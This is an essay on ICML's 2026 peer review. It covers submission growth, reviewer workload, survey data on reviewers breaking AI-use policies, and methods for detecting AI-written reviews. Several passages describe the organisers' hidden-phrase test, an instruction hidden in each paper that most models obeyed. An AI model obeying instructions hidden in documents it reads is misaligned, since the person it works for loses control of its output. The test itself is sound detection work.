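Area chairs averaged 14 papers in 2026. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* describes how one of them, Lei Mao, handled 16, more than Mao had received at any earlier conference. Mao found the work hard, and it took time from working days and weekends. At 3.8 reviews per paper, 16 papers come with about 60 reviews to read and check, plus the authors' replies. This is one person's experience, and the average area chair had even more papers in 2024, about 19 if the fact sheet is complete. But if area chairs are stretched, they have less time to notice a careless or machine-written review.

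### Why submissions grew

The simplest explanation for the growth in submissions is that more people were writing papers. The number of authors at ICML rose from 18,535 in 2023 to 76,159 in 2026, slightly faster than the number of submissions. This gives little support to the idea that a fixed group of researchers was writing more papers, which would have made submissions grow faster than the number of authors. Longer author lists could hide some increase in individual output, because they add authors without adding papers.

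Growth through newcomers also helps explain why experienced reviewers are scarce. First-time authors submit papers but do not yet qualify to review, and a quickly growing field has many of them.

Machine learning was already growing quickly before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. ICML attendance rose from 2,429 in 2017 to 6,483 in 2019. AI may have accelerated growth since then by making papers quicker to produce. *Rejoinder* attributes the growth in submissions partly to AI, which it says "substantially accelerates research output". Agarwal and colleagues, the program chairs of ICML 2026, write that generative AI has made the volume problem worse, and Verma points out that the surge coincided with rapid advances in LLMs.

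These are informed opinions, but none of them separates the effect of AI from that of other changes. Between 2023 and 2026, submissions rose by 277% at ICML and by 112% at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, although researchers in both fields could use the same AI tools. This suggests that the tools alone don't explain ICML's growth. Machine learning researchers may have adopted them sooner, but their field was also attracting far more people and money.

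The program chairs were particularly worried about "thinly sliced contributions", their term for many papers from the same authors with small variations on one theme. Splitting work this way gives authors more chances of acceptance and more lines on their CVs. Each paper also needs a full set of reviews, so turning one study into three papers requires about 11 reviews instead of four.

In 2023, about a quarter of authors had two or more submissions, 74 had at least ten and seven had at least twenty. On 77% of the papers, at least one author had another submission in the same cycle. A rule about related submissions might affect that many papers, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them came from splitting one project into several thin papers, because a busy laboratory can easily have several unrelated projects.

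Resubmission also adds to the volume, because a rejected paper usually goes to another conference, where new reviewers start again. ICML's full-paper deadline in 2026 fell just after ICLR and AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, had announced their decisions. ICLR had accepted 5,355 of its 19,525 papers, leaving about 14,000 that could be revised and sent to ICML. Even a quarter of those would have made up 14% of ICML's submissions. The timing was the same in 2025, so it cannot explain the jump by itself, but as each conference grows, it leaves more rejected papers for the next.

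Some conferences have tried to discourage unchanged resubmissions by asking authors to declare where they previously submitted a paper, but *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* notes that reviewers who know about an earlier rejection may hold it against the resubmission.

ICML may also have encouraged submissions by making attendance optional in 2026. In 2025, it normally required at least one author of each accepted paper to attend. In 2026, authors who stayed home needed only one virtual registration per paper. This made publishing at ICML cheaper and easier, especially for authors who had trouble paying for travel or getting a visa. The number of extra submissions this brought in is unknown, but the change coincided with the largest increase of the period.

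### How ICML tried to curb volume in 2026

ICML did not limit how many papers one person could submit. It tried instead to make marginal papers less rewarding.

The program chairs strengthened the rule on concurrent submissions to discourage authors from splitting one piece of work into several thin papers. ICML treated all papers with overlapping authors as prior work for one another, so a paper could be rejected if publishing another would leave it with too little that was new. Authors had to cite and discuss their related submissions and attach anonymised copies. ICML suggested that two papers should cite each other if a reader who had skimmed both would wonder how they differed.

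ICML could desk-reject every paper by anyone listed on an offending submission. The program chairs warned that this included group leaders who knew nothing about the abuse, which gave professors with many submissions good reason to check what their students were submitting.

Enforcement is harder, because two papers sliced from one study can go to different reviewers, who will not know about the overlap unless the authors disclose it. When the authors do disclose it, a conscientious reviewer has another paper to look at. Submissions doubled despite the stronger rule, though they might have grown even more without it.

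The other measure was a check on reviewers' scores, which Su and Su say are noisy and so encourage borderline submissions. In 2026 ICML asked every author with several submissions to rank them by quality, and compared the rankings with the scores.

Su and Su give the example of an author with four papers that received average scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3. The author ranks the third paper above the second, although reviewers scored it three points lower. The Isotonic Mechanism finds the scores closest to the originals that do not contradict the author's ranking. Here it gives the second and third papers 5.5 each and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Both papers' scores move by 1.5 points, so their reviews may deserve another look. ICML told area chairs roughly how large the difference between a paper's original and adjusted scores was, but not which score was higher.

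Some evidence suggests that the rankings are informative. In a pilot at ICML 2023, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions. Over the next 16 months, the papers that authors had ranked first received on average twice as many citations as those they had ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, authors had ranked 17 first. The rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did, although citations are an imperfect measure of quality and authors may promote their favourite papers harder.

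Asking authors to rank their own papers will probably do little to restrain submission volume. A weak paper that gets a lucky score is more likely to attract attention if its author ranked it low, so speculative submissions become slightly less attractive. But ranking was optional, and an author whose only submission was a borderline paper had nothing to rank. Flagged papers could also add to the reviewing load in the short term, since an area chair who distrusted the reviews could call in emergency reviewers.

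## What reviewers said in surveys about workload and AI

Reviewers may differ in whether they can manage five or six papers. ICML's organisers surveyed reviewers about AI twice in November 2025, while drafting the rules for 2026, and again in July 2026, after authors had received their decisions. The July questionnaire had no question about workload, but reviewers brought it up themselves.

### The surveys of November 2025

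Agarwal and colleagues sent the first survey to 1,100 randomly chosen ICML 2025 reviewers, and 150 replied. The survey offered a choice of two policies, both of which allowed some AI use. Under the stricter one, reviewers could use an LLM in limited ways but could not give it the submission. Several respondents asked why the organisers weren't considering a complete ban, so the organisers sent 500 other reviewers a second survey with a ban as the stricter option, and 74 replied.

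The 74 respondents leaned slightly towards the ban as reviewers, by about 40% to 30%. About half said they would require it for their own papers as authors. With so few replies, the margin of error on the 40% is about 11 percentage points, so the survey was too small to establish which side was larger.

In Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), Ben Recht mocks the resulting policy as resting on "a semblance of objective quantitative social science". That is fair criticism of the estimates, but the organisers did not need precise estimates to decide to offer both policies. The survey probably overstated the demand for a ban, since only 16.2% of reviewers preferred it in 2026 and authors required it for 29.4% of papers rather than half. But the questions differed, because reviewers in 2026 could accept either policy and co-authors had to agree on one answer.

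The organisers also asked whether reviewers who preferred the looser rule would obey a ban. They concluded that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", and advised readers to take this with "a giant grain of salt". The question was hypothetical, respondents might want to look principled, and people who answer surveys may be more obedient than people who ignore them.

Reviewers mostly wanted help with writing. About 70% said they were likely or very likely to use an LLM to polish their own text, far more than for any other use. Explaining unfamiliar concepts and searching for related work came next, followed by summarising the paper. Agarwal and colleagues report that, on a separate question, about 40% of respondents said a ban on writing help would hamper them and they might stop reviewing altogether.

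### Opting out under a mandate

The organisers took that last answer as a reason not to impose a ban on what they called a "community of volunteer reviewers". But many of the reviewers they surveyed could not simply leave, because ICML 2025 required them to review as authors.

According to ICML, a reciprocal reviewer in 2026 could avoid reviewing if a qualified co-author took over or if the authors withdrew the paper by the full-paper deadline. An author with four submissions could also avoid it by withdrawing one, provided no remaining paper named that author as its reviewer. Some of the 40% who might have left would therefore have had to stay, and reviewers who stay unwillingly may break a ban on AI use.

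Under the two-policy system, most of these reviewers could instead keep reviewing and ask for Policy B. The exceptions were those who wanted writing help but whose co-authors required Policy A. Nobody has published a count of them.

### What reviewers admitted in July 2026

Kim and colleagues ran the third survey from 5 to 19 July 2026. It was anonymous and unpaid, and the program chairs sent it to everyone eligible. Of the 1,486 people who completed it, 1,311 were reviewers, 160 were area chairs and 19 were senior area chairs, and a few held more than one role.

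About half of the reviewers (662, or 50.5%) had used an LLM at some point in the process. The share was 22.5% under Policy A (165 of 732) and 91.5% under Policy B. Of the 425 Policy B reviewers, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one use that their policy explicitly forbade.

The 22.5% is striking because the organisers had worried mainly about reviewers who wanted Policy B but might have to follow Policy A. Most reviewers under Policy A had asked for it or accepted it, so people broke a ban they had agreed to and, in many cases, could have avoided.

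The share admitting a violation may also be too low. Another 154 reviewers either could not remember their policy or did not answer that question. Subtracting the figures for the two policies from the total shows that 108 of them (70%) had used an LLM. If all 154 had been under Policy A, the share admitting a violation would rise to 31%. Some may not have given their policy because they knew they had broken it, but by July, two months after the decisions, some had probably forgotten it.

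Policy A made no distinction between having an LLM correct a few sentences and having it write the whole review, so the 22.5% covers both. Across all reviewers who used an LLM, 73.8% had polished their own text with it, 66.5% had used it to understand the paper and 37.5% had used it to look at related work. Policy B allowed all three. Many Policy B reviewers went further:

| Use reported by Policy B reviewers | Share | Status under Policy B |
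|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Not addressed |
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | 24.2% | Forbidden |
| Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | Not addressed |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | Forbidden |
| Understanding, judging or answering the authors' reply | 15.3% | Not addressed |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Forbidden |
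| Combining the views of several reviewers | 4.5% | Not addressed |

The true share of Policy B reviewers who broke some part of the policy is probably above 36.5%, for two reasons. The list of uses that reviewers could tick did not include summarising the paper, which Policy B also forbade and which was the fourth most popular use in November. Kim and colleagues also could not tell from the names of the tools whether reviewers had kept to the privacy rule. ChatGPT made up 53.1% of the tools reviewers named, Claude 22.6% and Gemini 15.3%, but the same product may or may not train on a user's data, depending on the subscription and settings.

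### Time saved and quality

About 76% of the reviewers who used LLMs said they spent less time reviewing, while 12.5% said they spent more. About the same share, 76%, said their reviews were better, and 3.4% thought they were worse. Two-thirds reported less effort, and 57.2% were more confident in their judgement. Most felt the LLM made no difference to how far the review was their own, though 20.3% felt more ownership and 11.1% felt less.

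Most reviewers also said they had checked the LLM's output "very" or "extremely" carefully (83.7%) and would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews (82.6%). But more than one in six would not stand behind every claim, which is a lot for reviews that decide whether papers are published.

Careful checking takes time, which makes the reported savings a little hard to believe. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT helped reviewers summarise papers and phrase their judgements, but did not shorten reviewing overall because they had to verify what it wrote. LLMs have improved since, so reviewers in 2026 may have had less to correct. Kim and colleagues also caution that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But reviewers decide whether to use an LLM based on how much time they expect it to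 save, so even a mistaken belief that it saves time could lead someone with a deadline to use one.

### The reasons reviewers gave

The July survey provides the most direct evidence on why reviewers broke the rules. In an open question, reviewers were asked whether they felt that any of their own LLM use, "during this or other review cycles", might have been inappropriate. Kim and colleagues analysed answers from 527 reviewers. Those who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use often said that they had too much to review, had too little time or were unsure what was acceptable. One reviewer no longer felt full ownership of the review, and another thought the LLM might sometimes have changed their final judgement.

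Kim and colleagues call these reasons common but don't say how many of the 527 reviewers admitted to doubtful use or how many gave each reason, so "common" could mean a tenth of those who admitted to it or more than half. They did count other reviewers' reasons for not using LLMs, and they describe applying a fixed set of codes to all the free-text answers, so they could presumably have counted the reasons for doubtful use too.

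The question asked only whether any use had been inappropriate, so the reasons came from people who chose to add them. It also covered earlier cycles and other conferences. Reviewers who answered yes had not necessarily broken ICML's rules, since a Policy B reviewer may have felt uneasy about something that was allowed. A Policy A reviewer who polished a few sentences did break the ban, but may have seen nothing wrong in it and answered no. The paper does not report the reasons of the 165 Policy A violators separately.

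One of the quotations is also a respondent's guess, perhaps a good one, about other reviewers rather than an account of their own LLM use. Kim and colleagues quote "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load" as something that led respondents to rely on LLMs more than they had intended. The same words appear later in the paper, among the answers to a different question about good practice, where the respondent says that this feeling "is probably what drives many reviewers to LLMs".

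Uncertainty about the rules better explains what happened under Policy B than under Policy A. Policy B drew fine distinctions and did not mention checking technical correctness, the most common use outside its permitted list. A reviewer could sincerely wonder whether asking an LLM to check a proof counted as handing over judgement. Policy A prohibited LLM use. Its exception for web search and spelling checkers left a little room for confusion, since many such tools now contain LLMs, but that hardly explains pasting a paper into ChatGPT.

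Workload is the more plausible of the two reasons for Policy A, but it does not explain why some reviewers broke the rule and others kept it. ICML aimed for a similar load for everyone, yet more than three-quarters of the Policy A reviewers in the survey reported no LLM use. Among all non-users who gave a reason, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy. Others distrusted LLMs, wanted to form their own judgement or didn't need the help. A heavy load may tempt everyone while only some give in, but the survey did not measure how heavy each respondent found their load, how many papers they had, how long these took or how well they matched the reviewer's expertise.

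Some reviewers may also have broken the ban because they disagreed with it. At least 93.3% of LLM users, of non-users and of area chairs said a conference should permit at least one use of LLMs. Polishing text, understanding the paper and finding related work had the most support. Someone who considers polishing harmless needs little pressure to do it, especially if they struggle with written English. A third of respondents had spent less than three years at an institution that worked mainly in English.

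Workload was more prominent in the respondents' advice to conferences. In response to a question about how reviewers could write good reviews and keep a sense of ownership while using LLMs, 826 people gave answers. The change they most often wanted from conferences was a lighter load. They asked for fewer papers per reviewer and for better matching, arguing that reviewers need an LLM less when they work within their own field. They also wanted more recognition, so that reviewing would feel less like "an unpaid tax on doing research". Again, Kim and colleagues give no count.

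These requests show that many reviewers want less work, but they would want that whether or not their workload affected their AI use. The requests would also be difficult to grant, because if each reviewer had taken four papers instead of 5.2, ICML would have needed about 5,400 more reviewers to get the same number of main-track reviews. It would probably have had to extend the mandate to find many of them.

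In the published answers, no reviewer gives mandatory reviewing as a reason for using an LLM. The closest is the remark about an unpaid tax, but it is about a lack of reward. This is weak evidence against the idea that resentment of the mandate led to AI use, because Kim and colleagues quote only a small selection of answers and did not ask about the subject. They also did not ask whether respondents were reciprocal reviewers or volunteers.

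The survey data allow a rough comparison between reviewers who were also authors and those who were not. The survey asked respondents to tick every role they had held, and 940 of the 1,311 reviewers ticked "author". The other 371 had no submission, so the mandate should not have applied to them. If the 371 had used LLMs much less than the 940, that would support the case against mandatory reviewing, though authors may differ from non-authors in other ways and many of the 940 would have reviewed anyway. In examining how LLMs had affected reviewing, Kim and colleagues compared reviewers by career stage, experience, award and English-language background, but they report no comparison by authorship.

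### Area chairs

The mandate does not require anyone to serve as an area chair. ICML selects area chairs from senior researchers, partly through nominations, although serving does excuse an author with four or more submissions from reviewing. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the July survey, 75 (46.9%) had used an LLM for their duties, almost the same share as among reviewers. This suggests that AI use is not confined to people who were required to serve.

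Area chairs' use of LLMs is consistent with a heavy workload. An area chair had to digest about fourteen papers and their reviews. Among those who described their use, the most common uses were polishing text (47.2%) and combining the reviewers' views (45.8%). Fewer used an LLM to understand papers (16.7%) or draft parts of a meta-review (5.6%). Nearly three-quarters of the area chairs who used an LLM said it had saved time.

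It is unclear whether those 75 broke a rule. ICML's area chair instructions state the ban on generative AI twice, but Kim and colleagues, who include all four program chairs, write that area chairs had no specific guidance. The instructions also cover reviews that contain the hidden phrases, so ICML probably revised them during the cycle, and some area chairs may have read an earlier version without the ban. Others may have missed the ban because it takes up only two sentences of a long page. Of the non-users who explained why they abstained, 30.5% gave policy reasons, which included uncertainty over whether LLMs were allowed.

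If the written ban applied to area chairs, they broke it about twice as often as Policy A reviewers broke theirs. The reviewers received repeated reminders and risked having their own papers rejected, which could explain much of the difference.

### Who answered the July survey, and who did not

About 7% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey, and highly rated reviewers were overrepresented. Gold reviewers (the top quarter, who received free registration) made up 41% of the respondents who answered a question about awards, while the half of reviewers who received no award made up only 30%. If unwilling reviewers do worse work, as critics of the mandate suppose, the survey underrepresents the people whose answers matter most to the argument.

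Kim and colleagues adjusted for this by giving more weight to the under-represented groups, and the rates hardly changed, at 23.3% for Policy A violations and 35.9% for forbidden uses under Policy B. Reviewers without awards who answered the survey therefore broke the rules about as often as the others. But the adjustment can't correct for differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. A reviewer who skimmed five papers and submitted machine-written reviews of them has little reason to spend nine minutes, the median completion time, reporting this to the organisers.

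The survey also excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught using LLMs under Policy A, which slightly lowers the survey's violation rate. If 22.5% is right for everyone else under Policy A, adding back all 506 people caught would raise it to about 26%. The exclusion weakens the evidence on motives more, because nobody asked the known violators why they used LLMs.

Reviewers also had an incentive to shade their answers, even anonymously, because the request came from the same program chairs who had rejected 497 papers in March. Fear or embarrassment would make them under-report forbidden AI use, so the 22.5% is best read as a minimum. An AI-text classifier that Kim and colleagues ran on a sample of reviews also points to wider use. The stated reasons need more caution, because few people will admit they were bored, and reviewers who reported forbidden use might have preferred to blame overwork.

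### Surveys of reviewers elsewhere

Reviewers in other fields also complain about workload, including where reviewing is voluntary. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) surveyed 120 reviewers of research on how software is built. Two-thirds called their load high or very high. Respondents reviewed an estimated 25 to 32 papers a year on average, about two-thirds of them for conferences. Of the 120, 78 did more than the three reviews per submission that their community regards as fair.

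When asked what most often kept them from writing better reviews, 110 respondents chose heavy workload and competing priorities, and 64 chose papers too far from their expertise. ICML's respondents made the same two complaints, but this survey gives counts. Yet 70 of the 120 respondents did not use LLMs for reviewing at all. Those who did mostly used them to improve their wording (39) or make their reviews more polite (22). Eleven had an LLM summarise the paper, and one had it draft a full review.

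Most respondents had not turned to AI, although almost all of them blamed workload for weak reviews. Overload may make AI use more likely, but it doesn't always lead to it. The sample was also older and more established than ICML's: 81 of the 120 held tenured posts and only four (3%) were doctoral students, compared with 37% at ICML. Bogner and Verdecchia warn that real use is probably higher and more questionable than their respondents reported. They don't report whether the most heavily loaded reviewers used LLMs more, but they have published the individual answers, so someone could check.

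Journal reviewers, who can decline any request, also use AI. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* surveyed researchers in the physical sciences, but only 348 of the 30,570 invited replied. Of those, 32% had used generative AI when reviewing, most often to improve the grammar and flow of a review they had written. According to UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?*, 13% of reviewers uploaded whole manuscripts to chatbots to summarise or digest them. But 57% of respondents would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write the report on one of their own papers.

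The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and found higher use. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53% of reviewers used AI tools, and that the share was 87% among early-career researchers. Respondents named a lighter workload as one of the benefits. Frontiers was arguing for wider use of AI in publishing, so it had an interest in a high figure.

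| Survey | Respondents | Share who used AI in reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontiers, May–June 2025 | 1,645 researchers in many fields | 53% of reviewers |
| IOP Publishing, August 2025 | 348 researchers in the physical sciences | 32% |
| Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026 | 120 software engineering reviewers | 42% |
| Kim and colleagues, July 2026 | 1,311 ICML reviewers | 50.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, July 2026 | 160 ICML area chairs | 46.9% |

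The differences between the rows mean little because the samples, dates and questions differ. But ICML's overall rate isn't unusual, even though ICML requires many of its reviewers to serve and these journals don't. IOP Publishing compares its 32% with a 2024 survey by Wiley, another publisher, in which 12% of researchers said they used AI to help with peer review. Part of that gap may come from asking different people, but journal workloads probably didn't grow nearly as fast in a year. The increase is more likely to have come from AI tools getting better and more familiar.

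Machine learning researchers also seem fairly open to AI in reviewing when a conference controls it. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 people, mostly authors and reviewers at leading machine learning conferences, in August and September 2025. It found 44% in favour of conferences generating official AI reviews and 56% against. In ICML's July survey, 53.9% supported a trial of clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, 29.9% opposed it and 16.1% were unsure. More than half of the supporters wanted the AI review only for authors who asked for one. A trial is easier to accept than a permanent practice, so the difference between the surveys may overstate how much opinion shifted.

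## Signs of AI use found in the reviews

The text of a review can reveal AI use that the reviewer might not admit in a survey. ICML's organisers ran the hidden-phrase test on reviews under both AI policies and checked a sample of reviews with Pangram, a commercial classifier that estimates from wording alone whether AI wrote a text. The hidden-phrase test flagged 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban on AI use, while Pangram's results suggest that AI contributed to about half of those reviews.

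### How the hidden-phrase test works

For each paper, the organisers drew the two phrases for the hidden instruction at random from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. Software searched the reviews for them, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was pointing it out. Agarwal and colleagues report that in trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

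The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its main advantage is that it assumes nothing about how people write. A classifier has to learn what human prose looks like, and may misclassify a review written in an unusual style. The organisers choose the hidden phrases at random, so they can calculate how often an honest review would contain both by chance.

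Suppose, for illustration, that every honest review contained seven phrases from the dictionary. The chance that both chosen phrases were among them would be about (7/170,000)², or 1 in 590 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 11,000, close to the organisers' figure of 1 in 10,000.

Their figure applies to all 53,000 reviews together. If it applied to each review separately, ICML should have expected to accuse about five innocent people.

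A match is therefore very strong evidence that an LLM read the paper and that some of its output ended up in the review, but it does not show how much of the review the LLM wrote. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that the reviewer used an LLM "at some point when composing the review".

### The reviewers it caught

The test flagged 795 reviews under Policy A. They were written by 506 people, between 4% and 5% of the reviewers working under the ban. The 506 included 398 reciprocal reviewers whose papers, 497 in total, ICML rejected. ICML removed 51 of the 506 from the reviewer pool because the test flagged more than half of their reviews.

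In the first version of ICML's announcement, Agarwal and colleagues described all 506 reviewers caught breaking the ban as reciprocal reviewers, meaning that they owed ICML a review. On 26 March they corrected the number to 398. The other 108 were not reviewing on behalf of any active submission.

Kim and colleagues report that under Policy B, where a match carried no penalty, the test flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews, or nearly 1,000. So the flag rate was about twice as high where reviewers could use LLMs for some purposes.

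A flag is weaker evidence of a violation under Policy B, because a reviewer who uploaded the paper and had an LLM polish their text in the same conversation, as the policy allowed, could have ended up with the phrases without asking the LLM to judge anything. Policy B also attracted people who wanted to use LLMs, so the gap between 1.5% and 2.9% partly reflects who chose which policy.

### Whether reciprocal reviewers broke the ban more often

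Reciprocal reviewers were 79% of those caught, but neither ICML nor Kim and colleagues have published what share of all reviewers under Policy A they made up. If they were also 79% of that pool, they were caught breaking the ban as often as other reviewers, and if they were half of it, they were caught nearly four times as often.

The table shows how much depends on it, based on the 10,687 main-track reviewers under Policy A and the assumption that all 506 people caught were among them.

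| Reciprocal reviewers' share of the pool | Caught among reciprocal reviewers | Caught among the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.7 |
| 60% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 1.6 |
| 79% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 4.1% | 10.1% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 3.9% | 20.2% | 0.2 |

The nomination rule gives a rough range for the share of Policy A reviewers who were reciprocal reviewers. Assuming no exemptions, its two-paper cap required at least 11,959 reciprocal reviewers. Policy B had only 6,623 reviewers, so even if all of them were reciprocal reviewers, at least 5,336 more worked under Policy A, or 50% of its reviewers. If none of the 486 reviewers whom area chairs invited late was a nominee, the share was at most 95%.

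So the rule is consistent with reciprocal reviewers being anywhere from a fifth as likely to nearly four times as likely as other reviewers to get caught. Exemptions widen this range. ICML exempted papers on which no author was qualified to review, and the organisers of ICLR 2027 write that such papers account for much of the recent rise in machine learning submissions. If a quarter of ICML's main-track papers were exempt, the lowest possible share would fall from 50% to 22%.

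These extremes are unlikely, since nominees were probably spread across both policies. If they made up 69% of each pool, as the rule implies if no one was exempt and each nominee served for two papers, they were caught about 1.7 times as often as the others. But many nominees must have served for only one paper, which would raise their share. ICML's rule that authors who demanded Policy A had to accept it themselves probably also moved more nominees than volunteers into that pool. If the nominees' share of that pool were ten percentage points higher, the difference would disappear.

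Even the exact share would not settle the matter, because the 108 others weren't necessarily volunteers. Some may have had to review under the four-paper rule, and others may have reviewed on behalf of a paper that was withdrawn too late to release the reviewer under ICML's rules. And some of the 398 would have volunteered anyway.

The 79% figure is therefore no evidence either way about whether the mandate caused AI use. ICML should have most of the records needed to compare required reviewers with volunteers, since it collected the nominations and knows who submitted each paper.

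### What Pangram found

Kim and colleagues ran Pangram, which labels a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, on 800 main-track reviews. They drew 100 reviews from each of the eight combinations of paper policy, reviewer choice and reviewer assignment, then weighted the results to represent all 90,822 main-track reviews.

It classed 52.2% of the reviews of Policy A papers as human-written (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 58.4%), compared with 37.0% for Policy B papers (31.3% to 42.7%). The rest were either AI-generated or mixed. Kim and colleagues do not give separate figures for those two groups, so the remaining 48% of reviews under the ban cannot all be counted as AI-written.

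The results also differ according to what reviewers had asked for:

| Reviewer's preference | Assigned policy | Reviews classed as human-written | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Policy A | 59.0% | 52.8–65.2% |
| Either | Policy A | 47.4% | 41.2–53.7% |
| Either | Policy B | 37.0% | 27.6–46.4% |
| Policy B | Policy B | 29.0% | 20.1–37.9% |

Among reviewers under the ban, the share of human-written reviews was about 12 percentage points higher for those who had asked for the ban than for those who had merely accepted it, a difference probably too large to be chance. This fits the idea that people are more likely to follow a rule they want. But asking for the ban shows willingness to go without AI, which is different from willingness to review, since a keen reviewer may have ticked "either" and a reluctant one may have asked for the ban on principle.

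For reviewers who had asked for the ban, Pangram classed about 41% of their reviews as AI-generated or mixed. Either many of these reviewers broke a rule they had chosen, or Pangram was often wrong.

### How reliable the classifier is

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and four other classifiers on about 50,000 reviews of known origin. They started with 3,499 reviews written for conferences in 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. They then had LLMs produce new reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. In some cases the LLM received only the paper and the reviewing guidelines. In others it expanded a person's main points, about 163 words on average, into a review of about 679 words, or polished a complete human review without seeing the paper.

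On the harder part of the collection, which used newer models and more varied prompts, Pangram gave these labels:

| How the review was produced | "AI" | "Mixed" | "Human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| An LLM polished a person's review | 3.1% | 22.2% | 74.7% |
| An LLM expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 5.8% | 1.6% |

Pangram also labelled as "AI" about 98% of the reviews that LLMs had written without any human input. It is very good at distinguishing fully human reviews from fully AI-written ones, but much less good at judging anything in between. It misses three-quarters of LLM-polished reviews, all of which would have broken Policy A. It labels reviews that LLMs wrote from a person's own points almost exactly as it labels those written without human input.

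A different classifier could have given ICML very different numbers. GPTZero, another commercial product, performed almost as well as Pangram on the clear cases. But it labelled only 10.5% of the polished reviews "Human" and nearly all the rest "Mixed", while Pangram labelled 74.7% "Human". If many ICML reviewers used LLMs only for polishing, GPTZero would have labelled far fewer reviews "Human" than Pangram did.

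False alarms on honest reviews can't easily explain Pangram's results at ICML. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that Pangram may have been trained on their old reviews, which would make it look more accurate than it is. But Pangram's documentation gives an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 human texts, and NeurIPS (2026) cites internal and external audits that put it below 1 in 1,000. Even at 1 in 1,000, Pangram would wrongly flag only about 53 of the 53,000 Policy A reviews. The spelling and grammar checkers that Policy A tolerated don't convincingly explain the results either, because Grammarly-style edits did not noticeably raise the rate at which Pangram labelled human reviews "AI", although translation by an LLM did.

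Tests of Pangram use older prose because nobody has a large set of reviews from 2026 that are certain to be free of AI. People who read LLM output every day may have started to write like it. If so, Pangram would make more mistakes on current reviews than on those from 2017, though it would have to make an enormous number to account for half of the current reviews.

Polishing alone does not seem to explain the results. If Policy A reviewers had used LLMs to polish every review and for nothing else, Pangram would have given about 25% of the reviews a label other than "Human", based on the rates in the table. It actually gave such a label to 47.8% of the reviews of Policy A papers. At the same rates, this means LLMs must have contributed more than polish to at least 31% of the reviews.

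The 31% figure is only as reliable as the comparison with Saha and colleagues' collection, and real reviewers probably polish less carefully than they did. They told the LLM to preserve the content, withheld the paper and discarded any polished review that was more than a quarter longer than the original. When they attached the paper or left out the instruction to preserve content, LLMs often added points of their own, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the results "AI", up from 3%. Some ICML reviewers may have asked for better English and received new criticisms too. They would still have broken Policy A, but with less intention of handing their work to an LLM.

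### Why the three measures disagree

| Measure | Under Policy A | Under Policy B | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-phrase test | 1.5% | 2.9% | Reviews containing both phrases |
| Pangram | 47.8% | 63.0% | Reviews not classed as human-written |
| July survey | 22.5% | 91.5% | Reviewers who said they had used an LLM |

The Pangram figures are grouped by the paper's policy, and the others by the reviewer's policy. Some reviewers of Policy B papers could have worked under Policy A, so 63.0% somewhat understates AI use by Policy B reviewers.

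The hidden-phrase test gives the lowest figures because it detects AI use only if the reviewer gives the PDF to an LLM, the LLM follows the hidden instruction, and both phrases remain in the submitted review. It misses reviewers who use an LLM to polish a finished review without giving it the paper. Agarwal and colleagues say the test may catch only the most careless cases.

Some reviewers presumably concealed their AI use, but concealment is probably not the main reason for the low count. Policy B reviewers were allowed to upload papers and had much less to hide. Almost all of them said they had used an LLM, yet the test flagged only 2.9% of their reviews. Most AI use doesn't involve pasting an LLM's account of a paper straight into the review form.

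Pangram classifies text by its style, so it detects a much wider range of uses. It still misses anyone who asked an LLM to explain a theorem and then wrote the review unaided, which is probably why it found less AI use under Policy B than reviewers reported.

Under Policy A, the survey figure is less than half of Pangram's. It should have been higher, as it was under Policy B, because the survey question covered LLM use at any point. A reviewer who used an LLM for one paper out of five counts as a user in the survey, whereas Pangram would flag at most that one review. Many people who broke the ban seem to have ignored the survey or denied using an LLM. Pangram's errors may explain part of the gap, but the surveys very probably understate how common violations were.

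If about half of the Policy A reviews had some help from AI, the test found roughly one in thirty of those reviews, and the 506 people caught were a small and unusual fraction of those who broke the ban. Findings about this group, such as that 79% were reciprocal reviewers, may not hold for the many who used AI without leaving the phrases in their reviews.

### Comparison with ICLR

A few months earlier, Pangram had analysed every paper and review submitted to ICLR 2026, which publishes its reviews (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), which summarises a report in *Nature*, states that more than half of the 75,800 reviews showed some sign of AI use.

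Saha and colleagues think 21% is probably too high an estimate of the share of reviews written entirely by AI. Pangram labels over 90% of reviews expanded from a person's points as "AI", so the 21% likely includes many that contain the reviewer's own opinions. The broader figure, that more than half of reviews show some sign of AI, is less affected because it does not depend on separating mixed reviews from those written entirely by AI. Emi was also writing for the company that sells the classifier.

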